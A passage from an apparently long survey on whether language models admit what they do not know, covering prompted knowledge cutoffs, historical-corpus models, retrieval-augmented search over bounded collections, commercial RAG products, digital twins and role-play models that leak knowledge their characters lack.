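Chat training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model, in this case Claude, inevitably makes talkie's behavior anachronistic, and after this training the smaller version answered in listicles. Talkie's admissions that it doesn't know about the years after 1930 may therefore partly reflect Claude's feedback. TypewriterLM is a cleaner case because its example answers come from old books.

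### General models told to forget

Telling a general model to answer as if its knowledge ended in 1913 takes much less work than training a model only on text from before then. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, compared several wordings of this kind of instruction. Their basic prompt gave a cutoff date and told the model to disregard everything later. In "self-recall", the model first restated its cutoff in a short sentence. In "question-recall", it first noted relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years.

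They tested these prompts on 900 events from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, all of which the model could date correctly without a cutoff. They asked the model whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with a cutoff zero to nine years before the event, so the correct answer was always "No". With the basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 72.0% of the time on average. It did worst, at 67.3%, when the cutoff was the year of the event. Self-recall followed by question-recall raised the average to 89.5%.

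Models did worse when later knowledge mattered only indirectly, as in questions about the consequences of an event after the cutoff. GPT-4o chose the right answer to 50.5% of these with the basic prompt and 66.4% with both kinds of recall. Asking it to think step by step reduced the figure to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads the model to bring up facts it should ignore.

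A model also succeeds in the 900-event test by denying that an event took place, not by admitting ignorance. Someone in 1910 who heard an unfamiliar battle's name could honestly say only that he didn't know of it, since it might have taken place centuries earlier in a country he had never read about. The test's yes-or-no format doesn't allow that answer.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that a prompted cutoff changes a model's claims about its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. For each of 2,226 dated facts about American inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures, the model had to choose a value and, in the same choice, state whether it knew the outcome or was predicting it. When the prompt told GPT-5 to assume the date was shortly before the outcome, its claims to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy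 barely changed.

These admissions of ignorance were therefore largely false. Even when it was not asked to pretend it was a different date, GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of the facts, but it got 76% right on the questions that Qian and colleagues screened against easy guesses, where chance is about 27%. Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it claimed to know outcomes until early 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a chat model can make both mistakes at once, declaring too early a cutoff while inventing answers about events long after its real one.

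Göttlich and colleagues are right that prompting can't remove hindsight. When a corpus-only model says it doesn't know who won an election in 1936, the admission is true unless later text leaked into its training data. If GPT-5 said the same under instruction, it would be pretending not to know. This is a reason to trust a historical model's admissions, but it doesn't show that the model makes them often. The small date-limited models that Qian and colleagues tested can't settle that question, because they scored near chance both before and after their cutoffs.

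### What talkie and its twin could test

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Because the two models differ mainly in their training data, they offer the closest comparison for judging whether models trained on a bounded corpus admit what they do not know better than general models do.

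*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has already compared talkie with its twin. Its 866 questions come from English texts of 1831 to 1930, and it measured which of several answers each model gave the highest probability. Some of the wrong answers were wrong only because their style did not fit the period. On knowledge and inference, the untuned talkie chose correctly 44.0% of the time and its twin 34.1%, but talkie's chat version did so only 25.1% of the time. The benchmark also has 62 abstention questions about information that nobody had at the time. These would be a suitable test of whether talkie admits what it does not know, but the twin's training data probably contains many of the answers, so they would test how well the twin pretends not to know them.

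A test of honesty would first require giving talkie and its twin the same chat training. Questions about invented people and events from before 1930, such as the maiden speech of a nonexistent member of Parliament in 1894, would work well because their vocabulary appears in both models' training text. Questions about events later than both models' training text would show whether unfamiliar words make abstention harder for talkie.

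In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), the preferred answer about an invented event within the model's period is that the model has no record of it, and the preferred answer about an event after the cutoff is that it happened too late for the model to know. If Talkie were trained on such examples, it could learn to give the second answer simply because a question contains a date after 1930. The test should therefore include questions with no date, such as who Adolf Hitler was.

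Even this comparison would have a weakness, because web text probably contains more casual admissions of ignorance than printed books do, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model picks up such habits from its corpus. Counting admissions in both models before chat training would show how much they already differed. Talkie was also trained on badly transcribed pages and does worse than its twin even on questions suited to 1930, so researchers should also compare how often each model declines questions that both can answer.

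## Searching a bounded collection: more admissions of ignorance or fewer?

Most people who want answers from an archive connect a general model to a search program, which costs far less than training a model on the archive. By Goldberg's argument, this should also be safer, except when the archive can't answer the question. If the search then found nothing, the model could report that, but search programs almost always return something.

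### Why the search always finds something

The system that Thakur and colleagues built for DeclineCraft, their benchmark on the Minecraft wiki, works in a typical way. Software first cut the wiki's 2,642 pages into 11,612 passages of up to 1,500 characters. An embedding model then turned each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it too, and the program picks the 20 passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A separate keyword search picks 20 passages that share words with the question. The program then merges the two rankings by giving each passage a score:

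score = sum of 1 ÷ (60 + rank) over the rankings in which the passage appears

A passage that comes first in both rankings scores 1/61 + 1/61, or about 0.033. A passage that comes first in one ranking and doesn't appear in the other scores about 0.016. The five passages with the highest scores go into the model's input, along with the question and some instructions.

No step checks whether a passage answers the question. The score depends only on rank, so the best passage for an unanswerable question can get the same score as the best passage for an answerable one. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page. In the paper's example, a user asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A search could return one passage that names the director and another about an award the film won. Both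 look relevant, but neither gives the director's birth year.

A system can instead set a minimum similarity and abstain when no passage reaches it. Thakur and colleagues mention a medical system, Almanac, that does this. A minimum should work for questions far from the collection but much less well for those close to it. Chen and colleagues show the difference with SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension. They counted how many of a question's words appeared in a passage. This count ranked a question that the passage answered above an unrelated one 99.3% of the time, but above an unanswerable one that people had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A threshold might therefore make a system that searches the merchant's letters abstain on a question about the Battle of Britain, but probably not on one about the price of indigo in a month with no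 surviving letters.

### One search on the Minecraft wiki

DeclineCraft's 300 unanswerable questions are mostly of this second kind. Thakur and colleagues produced them the same way as the 700 answerable ones. A model read three random passages from the old wiki and wrote a short scene, such as a player taming a horse with golden carrots. The program then searched for passages related to the scene, using the old wiki for answerable questions and pages created after March 2025 for unanswerable ones. It picked one of the five best matches at random, and the model turned a fact from that passage into a question. A second model checked that the old wiki contained the answers to the answerable questions and not to the others. The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones, including one about a creeper (a Minecraft monster) wielding a diamond sword.

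This matters because models could otherwise pass the test by noticing differences in wording. A simple classifier given the phrasing but not the names of items scored 0.57 at telling the two sets apart, where 0.5 is chance. The scenes also draw the search toward passages unrelated to the missing fact. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the five retrieved passages included at least one that the scene was based on. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, the mean correct abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

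Thirteen of the 27 models can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning ("thinking"), making 40 configurations. Each answered every question without search, with one search, and with repeated search. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations.

| | No search | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
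| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: marks earned | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised the correct abstention rate in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. In 33 configurations, the model abstained more often on unanswerable questions and also attempted more of the answerable ones. A likely reason is that the passages give the model something to check the question against. Without them, it has only a general familiarity with the game, which makes guessing easy. For example, when the input includes the wiki's list of horse armours, the model can detect that copper is missing.

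The effect of search varied widely between models. With thinking off, search raised the abstention rate from 6.0% to 83.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 2.0% to 69.7% for Command A, but only from 8.7% to 13.0% for Qwen3-Next. The effect is smaller if premise denials count as abstentions, with the average rising from 49.5% to 70.2%.

Some of the gain may come from the wording of the prompts. Both prompts told the model to refuse if it lacked the answer, but the refusal they supplied began "I do not know the answer" without search and "The provided context does not contain the answer" with search. Models may refuse more often when the refusal faults the context than when it admits ignorance, but Thakur and colleagues did not test the two sentences separately. Wording alone seems unlikely to account for a rise of 39 points.

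### More searching, fewer admissions

In the repeated condition, the model first judged whether its five passages were enough to answer the question. If it judged them insufficient, it wrote up to five follow-up queries and received more passages, for at most two extra rounds. The correct abstention rate fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while scores on the answerable questions rose by only 0.8 points.

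One question was what types of Sulfur Cube exist. The creature has twelve types and was added to the game after the wiki copy ended. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B invented three: Normal, Charged and Explosive. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it had found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered that this was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and came in three sizes.

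Thakur and colleagues can't say exactly which part of repeated search lowers the rate of correct abstention, because the procedure changes the queries, adds text and has the model assess itself. The amount of text seems to be part of the cause. For 11 models, the mean correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages from a single search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated search.

They also varied the number of passages for eight models. Going from one passage to five raised scores on answerable questions from 54.7% to 70.4% and lowered correct abstention from 58.5% to 52.4%. Many archive owners would accept that tradeoff. Going from five to ten raised scores by only another 1.8 points and lowered correct abstention by another 2.5, which is harder to justify.

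Refining the search had a similar but weaker effect. Query rewriting uses another model to turn the question into three short search queries, and reranking reorders the results. The table gives averages for 12 models, each given five passages from one search.

| Search method | Correct abstention | Marks on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings only | 52.2% | 70.6% |
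| Both | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Both, with reranking | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Both, with rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Both, with reranking and rewriting | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Adding rewriting and reranking together lowered the correct abstention rate of all 12 models, but most of the changes were small. Only 3 of the 60 single-model comparisons with the standard method were statistically significant. The drop across all 12 models suggests that a search that is better at finding the right passage also finds more passages that seem to contain the answer but don't. Plain keyword search produced the most admissions of ignorance and the fewest right answers.

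Thinking had its clearest effect without search, where it lowered the correct abstention rate by 14 points on average. Thakur and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question with and without thinking. Thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. Apparently, a model that reasons about an unfamiliar item often concludes that it does not exist. If premise denials count as abstentions, the 14-point average drop disappears.

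With one search, thinking made almost no difference to the average abstention rate. It raised the rate by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount for the other seven. People building a search system therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will be more or less likely to admit what it does not know.

### A study that found the opposite

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, reported that search makes models abstain less. Most of them worked at Google, and they presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They wanted to separate two causes of wrong answers, a search that fails to find what the model needs and a model that fails to use what the search found. This required a definition:

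a question Q has sufficient context C if and only if there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

The passages are sufficient if they support an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true or known in advance. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. It is sufficient if the passages add that he took the train from Paris to Marseille. The model may combine facts from several passages but may not supply a missing fact. For example, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

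Joren and colleagues used a model to sort questions from three public datasets by this definition. FreshQA's questions are about facts that change over time, while most questions in HotpotQA and Musique require several facts. The passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the Musique questions.

Adding passages reduced abstentions from 100% of questions to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. When the passages were insufficient, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that needed several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text makes a model more confident.

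### Why the two studies disagree

These falls in abstention are measured across all questions, including those that the passages answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where the passages were sufficient for 77.4% of questions. A perfect system that relied only on the passages would have abstained on the other 22.6%, which is close to Gemini's 18.6%, so much of the fall was desirable. DeclineCraft's correct abstention rate uses only unanswerable questions, so additional correct answers can't lower it.

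The starting abstention rates also differ. A model that already abstains on every question can't abstain more when search is added, but DeclineCraft's models started at 17.1%. Questions about current events probably cue a model to account for its knowledge cut-off, which questions about Minecraft, a game that has been popular for many years, don't do.

Joren and colleagues also tested five models on 115 hand-labelled questions. The passages were insufficient to answer about 45% of them, and the results below are for those questions.

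| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% |

The average abstention rate here is 58.8%, close to DeclineCraft's 56.4% with one search. With only about 52 questions, the match may be partly luck. Still, the two studies' results seem to differ mainly in how models behave without search. When given passages that lack the answer, models in both studies abstain somewhat more than half the time.

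The models' own knowledge explains more of the difference. On the three public datasets, the larger models answered 35–62% of the questions correctly even though the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from pretraining. Others came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, or from combining a fact in the passages with one the model knew. For example, a model asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in *Married... with Children* could find her name in the passages and remember the role. On the hand-labelled questions, the models were right much less often (8–23%) and abstained much more. They seem to abstain less when they have some relevant knowledge, which fits the argument from half-knowledge. DeclineCraft excludes most of that knowledge by using questions about later additions to the game.

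The instructions differed too. In their main prompt, Joren and colleagues asked for "an accurate and concise answer" based only on the search results and required the response to end with "The answer is:". They didn't mention declining to answer. A separate test with Mistral 7B allowed "I don't know" both with and without passages. On Musique, adding passages lowered the model's abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8% and raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, while wrong answers fell slightly. On HotpotQA, abstentions rose from 7.6% to 9.2%. Allowing a model to abstain therefore does not guarantee that it will abstain more often with search.

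Models often answer even when told to abstain. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 cases with insufficient passages, drawn from six datasets. The smallest model, with 135 million parameters, did worst. Four of the models also appear in DeclineCraft, so we can compare how often they declined on the two tests. The DeclineCraft figures are for one search with thinking off.

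| Model | Declined, six datasets | Abstained, DeclineCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 59.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.3% | 52.3% |

The two tests use different questions, instructions and ways of finding passages, but each model's rates on them differ by at most about seven points. For these models at least, the rate depends more on the model than on the test.

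The age of the models is a weak explanation. Joren and colleagues used models from 2024, and most of those in DeclineCraft are newer. But DeclineCraft also includes Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, and one search raised that model's correct abstention rate from 17.7% to 73.7%. Thakur and colleagues also found no significant link between a model's release date and its correct abstention rate.

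### Does a wider collection hide the gaps?

A web search can usually return somebody's opinion on anything, which may make gaps harder to notice than in a search of one person's letters. If so, a bounded collection has an advantage whatever model reads it. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with several collections.

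Their benchmark has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the American state. The models could search up to ten times. In the main comparison, which used Wikipedia, search raised the share of correct answers on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

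That fall depends heavily on one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, rose slightly. The scoring is also more lenient than DeclineCraft's, since a model that corrects a false premise counts as having abstained. That makes sense for a question that assumes tigers lay eggs.

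These questions also differ from most questions about an archive. No document could reveal who won a future World Cup, so search can only distract the model. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 correctly responded without search that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by asking which shooting was meant. After one search, it named a band that was on stage during a 2004 shooting in Ohio. An archive's users could easily run into this second problem, because a question about "the captain" will match every captain in the letters.

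Xie and colleagues then compared four sources, with six models and the same questions.

| Source | Correct, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| C5, a noisy collection without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% |

The open web produced the most right answers and the fewest abstentions, as the argument for bounded collections predicts. But the gap is only 3.7 points, and GPT-4o mini abstained equally often with the web and with current Wikipedia. The size of the collection can't be the whole explanation either, because the 2018 copy of Wikipedia also did worse than the 2025 copy, while the noisy collection did about as well. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognise that a question has no answer, and that the web's mix of good and bad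 evidence makes this harder.

The content of the retrieved documents seems to matter more than their source. Xie and colleagues used a model to label each document by whether it contained evidence that the question was unanswerable. The six models abstained on 89–99% of the unanswerable questions when every retrieved document contained such evidence, and on 16–20% when none did. Part of this difference must come from the questions themselves, since searches on obviously unanswerable questions will return more documents with such evidence. But these documents made up only 13–22% of what the search returned for unanswerable questions.

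A personal archive will have even fewer documents that say what is missing. A merchant's letters, for example, don't record the months in which he wrote none. An archivist could add a note listing the months for which nothing survives. Xie and colleagues tried something similar by adding ten artificial documents per question that explained why information on the subject was unavailable. Abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the search seldom ranked these documents highly. A precise note about missing months might do better, particularly if it is in the model's instructions, where the model will see it whatever the search returns.

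Changing the instructions helped more. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable raised abstention to 60.2%, and adding a few worked examples raised it to 63.4%, while correct answers fell by less than two points.

Their results on repeated search agree with DeclineCraft's. When they raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches. They also found that GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation. People normally use an archive this way, so somebody who has just had nine good answers about the merchant's purchases is more likely to get an invented answer to the tenth question.

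### Commercial products

The best-known test of commercial search systems examined legal research tools, which companies sold partly on the claim that search prevented invented cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study from 2024 published in a journal in 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 on its own but far more often than the advertising implied. The products and their underlying models have changed since, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

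*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a newer test of general-purpose products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. The three researchers, who all work for CustomGPT.ai, collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and loaded the same documents into each product. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these as "canaries", questions that a system relying on its documents should decline to answer. They asked each product every question three times, so each product had 54 attempts at the canaries.

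| Product | Model inside | Canaries answered, of 54 | Of those, correct | Abstained, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 | 6 | 3.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 33 | 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 6 | 11.1% |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97–98%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference in how they handled gaps.

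CustomGPT.ai, the authors' employer, has the best figure in the canary column, but its lead over OpenAI is not statistically significant. The authors also report less favorable results. When each wrong answer lost four points and every answered canary counted as wrong, CustomGPT.ai came last of the three and OpenAI first. In early trials, a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures were abstentions on questions that the retrieved text answered. The comparison was slightly uneven because the OpenAI and Google products were instructed to decline and CustomGPT.ai's was not, which if anything makes its canary result more impressive. The bigger weakness is the small sample of 18 questions.

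The study by do Rosario and colleagues counts every answered canary as a violation, even if the answer is right, but wrong answers are more serious failures. Google's product gave 20 of them, OpenAI's 6 and CustomGPT.ai's 3.

Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions in DeclineCraft after one search, but on only 1 of the 54 canary attempts. The two tests used different search software and instructions, and they also differed in what the model could already know. The canaries concern public facts, and the model got most of them right from memory, whereas it could not have known about later additions to the game. Questions about a private archive are closer to the Minecraft ones, because the model has almost certainly never read the documents in it. The risk is probably greatest for an archive that overlaps with public knowledge, such as the papers of a famous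 politician, where a model can mix what it remembers about the person with what the papers contain.

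## Systems built on one person's records

People build systems on one person's records mainly to get a model that speaks as the person, an assistant that remembers its user, or a tool that answers questions from the user's own documents. The records always leave out most of the person's life. But the underlying model was trained on text about many similar people, so it can usually produce a plausible answer about things the records don't cover.

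### Speaking as a person

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes a personal model that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences. It would work the way the user does, direct other AI agents and screen incoming messages for attacks. Gwern expects that prompting a fixed model won't be enough and wants one that keeps learning from its user, but rates the whole argument only "possible". The case for trusting such a model is that it shares its user's values and goals. That may make it loyal, but it doesn't supply facts missing from the user's records, such as what the user said at an unrecorded meeting.

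A model that has to speak for somebody will tend to fill gaps in that person's records with whatever is usual. Suppose the records show that a woman is married, in her fifties and worked for a software company, but don't mention children. If 80% of such women have children (an invented figure), a well-calibrated model will assign an 80% probability that she does. But if it has to write a scene from her home life, it will usually include children, and it will be wrong about most of the women who have none.

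Writing in the first person probably makes this worse, because people who write about their own lives know basic facts such as whether they have children, and a model that imitates memoirs will also imitate that certainty.

### An autobiography checked against the record

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) tested how much a model invents about her own life. In 2025 she had OpenAI models write 366 first-person anecdotes, one for every day of the year. Judging by the surviving logs, the models received a template, two example entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records. In July 2026 another language model compared the main scene of each entry with two memoirs, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and several smaller sources.

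| Verdict on the day's main scene | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The record supports it | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real people or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the record to tie it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| The record contradicts it | 19 | 5.2% |

Of the 366 days, 354 had no corroborated scene. Some of those 354 scenes may be true, because much of what happens to people leaves no record. Only the 19 contradicted scenes are demonstrably false.

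The recurring errors look like details typical of life stories. Several entries gave Renze children she doesn't have. Others described her as an ocean sailor, but in the record she lives on a sailboat in Mexico. The models also invented a near-fatal car accident in her adulthood, when she had actually had one as a teenager. In the last two cases, the models seem to have started with something real, or close to it, and added what usually happens in such stories. Most of the 12 corroborated scenes were public facts about her career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years.

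Renze also tested 60 of the days separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote new entries from the original kind of input, and the record supported none of their 120 scenes. GPT-5.4 also wrote a version with excerpts from her records, under instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know. The record supported 10 of those 60 scenes, so 83.3% still failed. The number of invented scenes with real people or settings rose from 1 to 26. The excerpts seem to have given the model real people and settings to use in its inventions, although Renze found that raters often disagreed about which scenes belonged in that category.

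The study's only subject is its author, Renze, who ruled on just four points herself. Language models assigned nearly all the verdicts. Two models from a different family agreed with the original verdicts on whether a scene had support for 95% and 98% of the days they checked, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every scene fails. The rubric also has no verdict for an entry that admits to having no story for the day. Some of the 83.3% could therefore be honest admissions, and the figure is a poor measure of how often the model would abstain if asked a question.

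### Digital twins that always answer

A digital twin is a model that predicts how a particular person would respond. For the dataset *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans each spend about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. They gave a model most of each person's answers as its corpus and had it predict the rest.

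The model's instructions tell it to answer as the person and to stay consistent with earlier answers. They don't mention declining. The scoring has no place for an abstention either. A prediction on a two-way question is either right or wrong, and on other questions:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between predicted and real answer ÷ range of possible answers)

The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. Random answers scored 59.2%, and people who answered the same questions again a few weeks later matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins' score was therefore a little over halfway between random guessing and a person's own consistency. Measuring accuracy this way is reasonable for a tool that predicts survey answers, where a refusal is useless, but it rewards guessing for the same reason that most question-and-answer benchmarks do.

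*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise has models choose a person's real reply from four candidates or write one themselves, with no option to abstain. Memory recall was among the models' weakest abilities in that test, so many replies that depended on a remembered fact must have been guesses.

Twin-2K-500 also gives some idea of what twins guess. One question asked whether people would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused, but only 4% of the twins did. Toubia and colleagues mostly ran the model on a setting that picks its most probable answer. If 55% of a group of similar people would accept the vaccine, that setting makes all of their twins accept it. Each twin's guess can then be reasonable, even though almost none of the twins represent the people who would refuse.

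That can't account for all the errors, because in two tasks the twins used the general model's knowledge rather than what similar people know. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The people's estimates shifted with a number mentioned beforehand, so many of them evidently didn't know. In a betting task, every twin chose the best strategy, which is always to back the likelier outcome, compared with about 30% of the people.

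### Facts the person could not know

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem directly in role-playing models. The researchers wrote questions for 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some concerned modern things that a historical character had never heard of, and others concerned people from outside the character's world. They asked each model whether the character knew of the thing or person at all, to which the right answer was "No". They also asked a factual question about the same thing or person, with five options, one of which was to decline.

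| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

Five of the six models nearly always recognised that the character couldn't know the answer, yet often answered the factual question anyway. To check whether these were lucky guesses, Han and colleagues took the cases about outside people in which a model had recognised the limit but still picked the true answer. They then had the model play the person in question and asked for a fact about that person. The same five models answered correctly in 78% to 100% of these cases, so they very likely had the knowledge and failed to withhold it. Multiple choice may make this failure look worse than it is in conversation, because the true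 answer is among the options.

The forbidden fact can also be in the model's own input. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes of the kind found in games. In one, two mechanics mention in Spanish that they have hidden a mirror in a warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish overhears them. A companion then asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, which makes it possible to subtract guesses:

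net use = share of replies naming the scene's hidden fact − share naming the twin's hidden fact

Across 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), net use was 66.7 points when the character didn't understand the speech and 72.2 when the character couldn't hear it. When asked separately, most of the models correctly stated what the character had perceived. In one reply, the character denied understanding the speech but still mentioned its subject: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

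The leading commercial models did much better. Net use was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and at most 5.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, although it reached 35.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of the good results were fragile. When Zhang changed the scene layout, character description and wording together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's net use rose from 0 to 21 points. Giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leak.

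An archive can contain things its subject never knew, such as an editor's footnotes or other people's letters about him. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, studied a similar situation with eight novels. They wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions, 2,442 about things a character could know at a given point in the story and 1,944 about things the character could not. Their system, ReverieMem, stores first-person summaries of the scenes a character took part in. It also labels every fact in the novel with the characters who could know it, so a search for one character returns only facts that character could know.

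| What the model could search | Answered correctly, character could know | Declined, character could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| The whole novel | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem without the limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem with random limits | 30.5% | 77.2% |

Searching the whole novel made the model better informed but much worse at declining to answer. The novel does contain the answers, and the search probably often found them, so this failure differs somewhat from inventing a price that appears in no letter. The random labels, a useful control, kept refusals high but cut correct answers by more than half, so the labels had to be accurate as well as restrictive. Tang and colleagues had a language model assign the labels and then checked them against the novel by hand, which would be slow for a large archive.

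### Teaching a persona to decline

Filters like these keep out facts that the person couldn't have known, but they don't help when the person knew the answer and the records leave it out. Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026), in *MusicTwins*, trained a model to decline such questions. Their system answers as a particular music listener and can take recordings as input. The corpus consists of up to 500 Reddit posts by each of 85 people. The model's instructions include a summary of the person drawn from these posts, and a search supplies up to ten relevant posts for each question.

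Each refusal question attaches a recording and asks about the person's own history with it, for instance when they first heard it or which performance they prefer. Liessens Dujardin and Miao wrote three kinds, which come progressively closer to what the posts contain:

- The posts mention neither the composer nor the work.
- The posts mention the composer but not the work.
- The posts mention the work but never give the detail in question.

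They added some questions with a false premise. The target answer is always a short refusal in the person's own voice. In an invented example, an accountant who returned to the piano at 35 hears Liszt's *La campanella* and is asked what about this piece brought her back. The model answer confirms the age and adds, "I can't pin it on this piece, I'm afraid." Confirming only what the records support is harder than refusing outright.

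The refusals made up 168 of 1,276 examples. In supervised training, the model learned to describe the recording, judge whether each retrieved post was relevant, and quote the useful ones before answering. Reinforcement learning followed, with full reward for a correct refusal and none for an incorrect one. On a validation set with four people who were not in the training data, the share of correct refusals rose from 35.7% to 85.7% after supervised training. The share fell when the training added questions that required guessing the person's taste, and reached 92.9% after reinforcement learning.

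The final test gave a weaker result. On 50 refusal questions about ten other new people, correct responses rose from 20 (40%) to 29 (58%). The 95% interval for the change runs from −4 to +40 points, so the training may have had no effect. Liessens Dujardin and Miao report only one figure for all 50 questions, so we can't tell whether questions about missing details of a known work were the hardest to decline.

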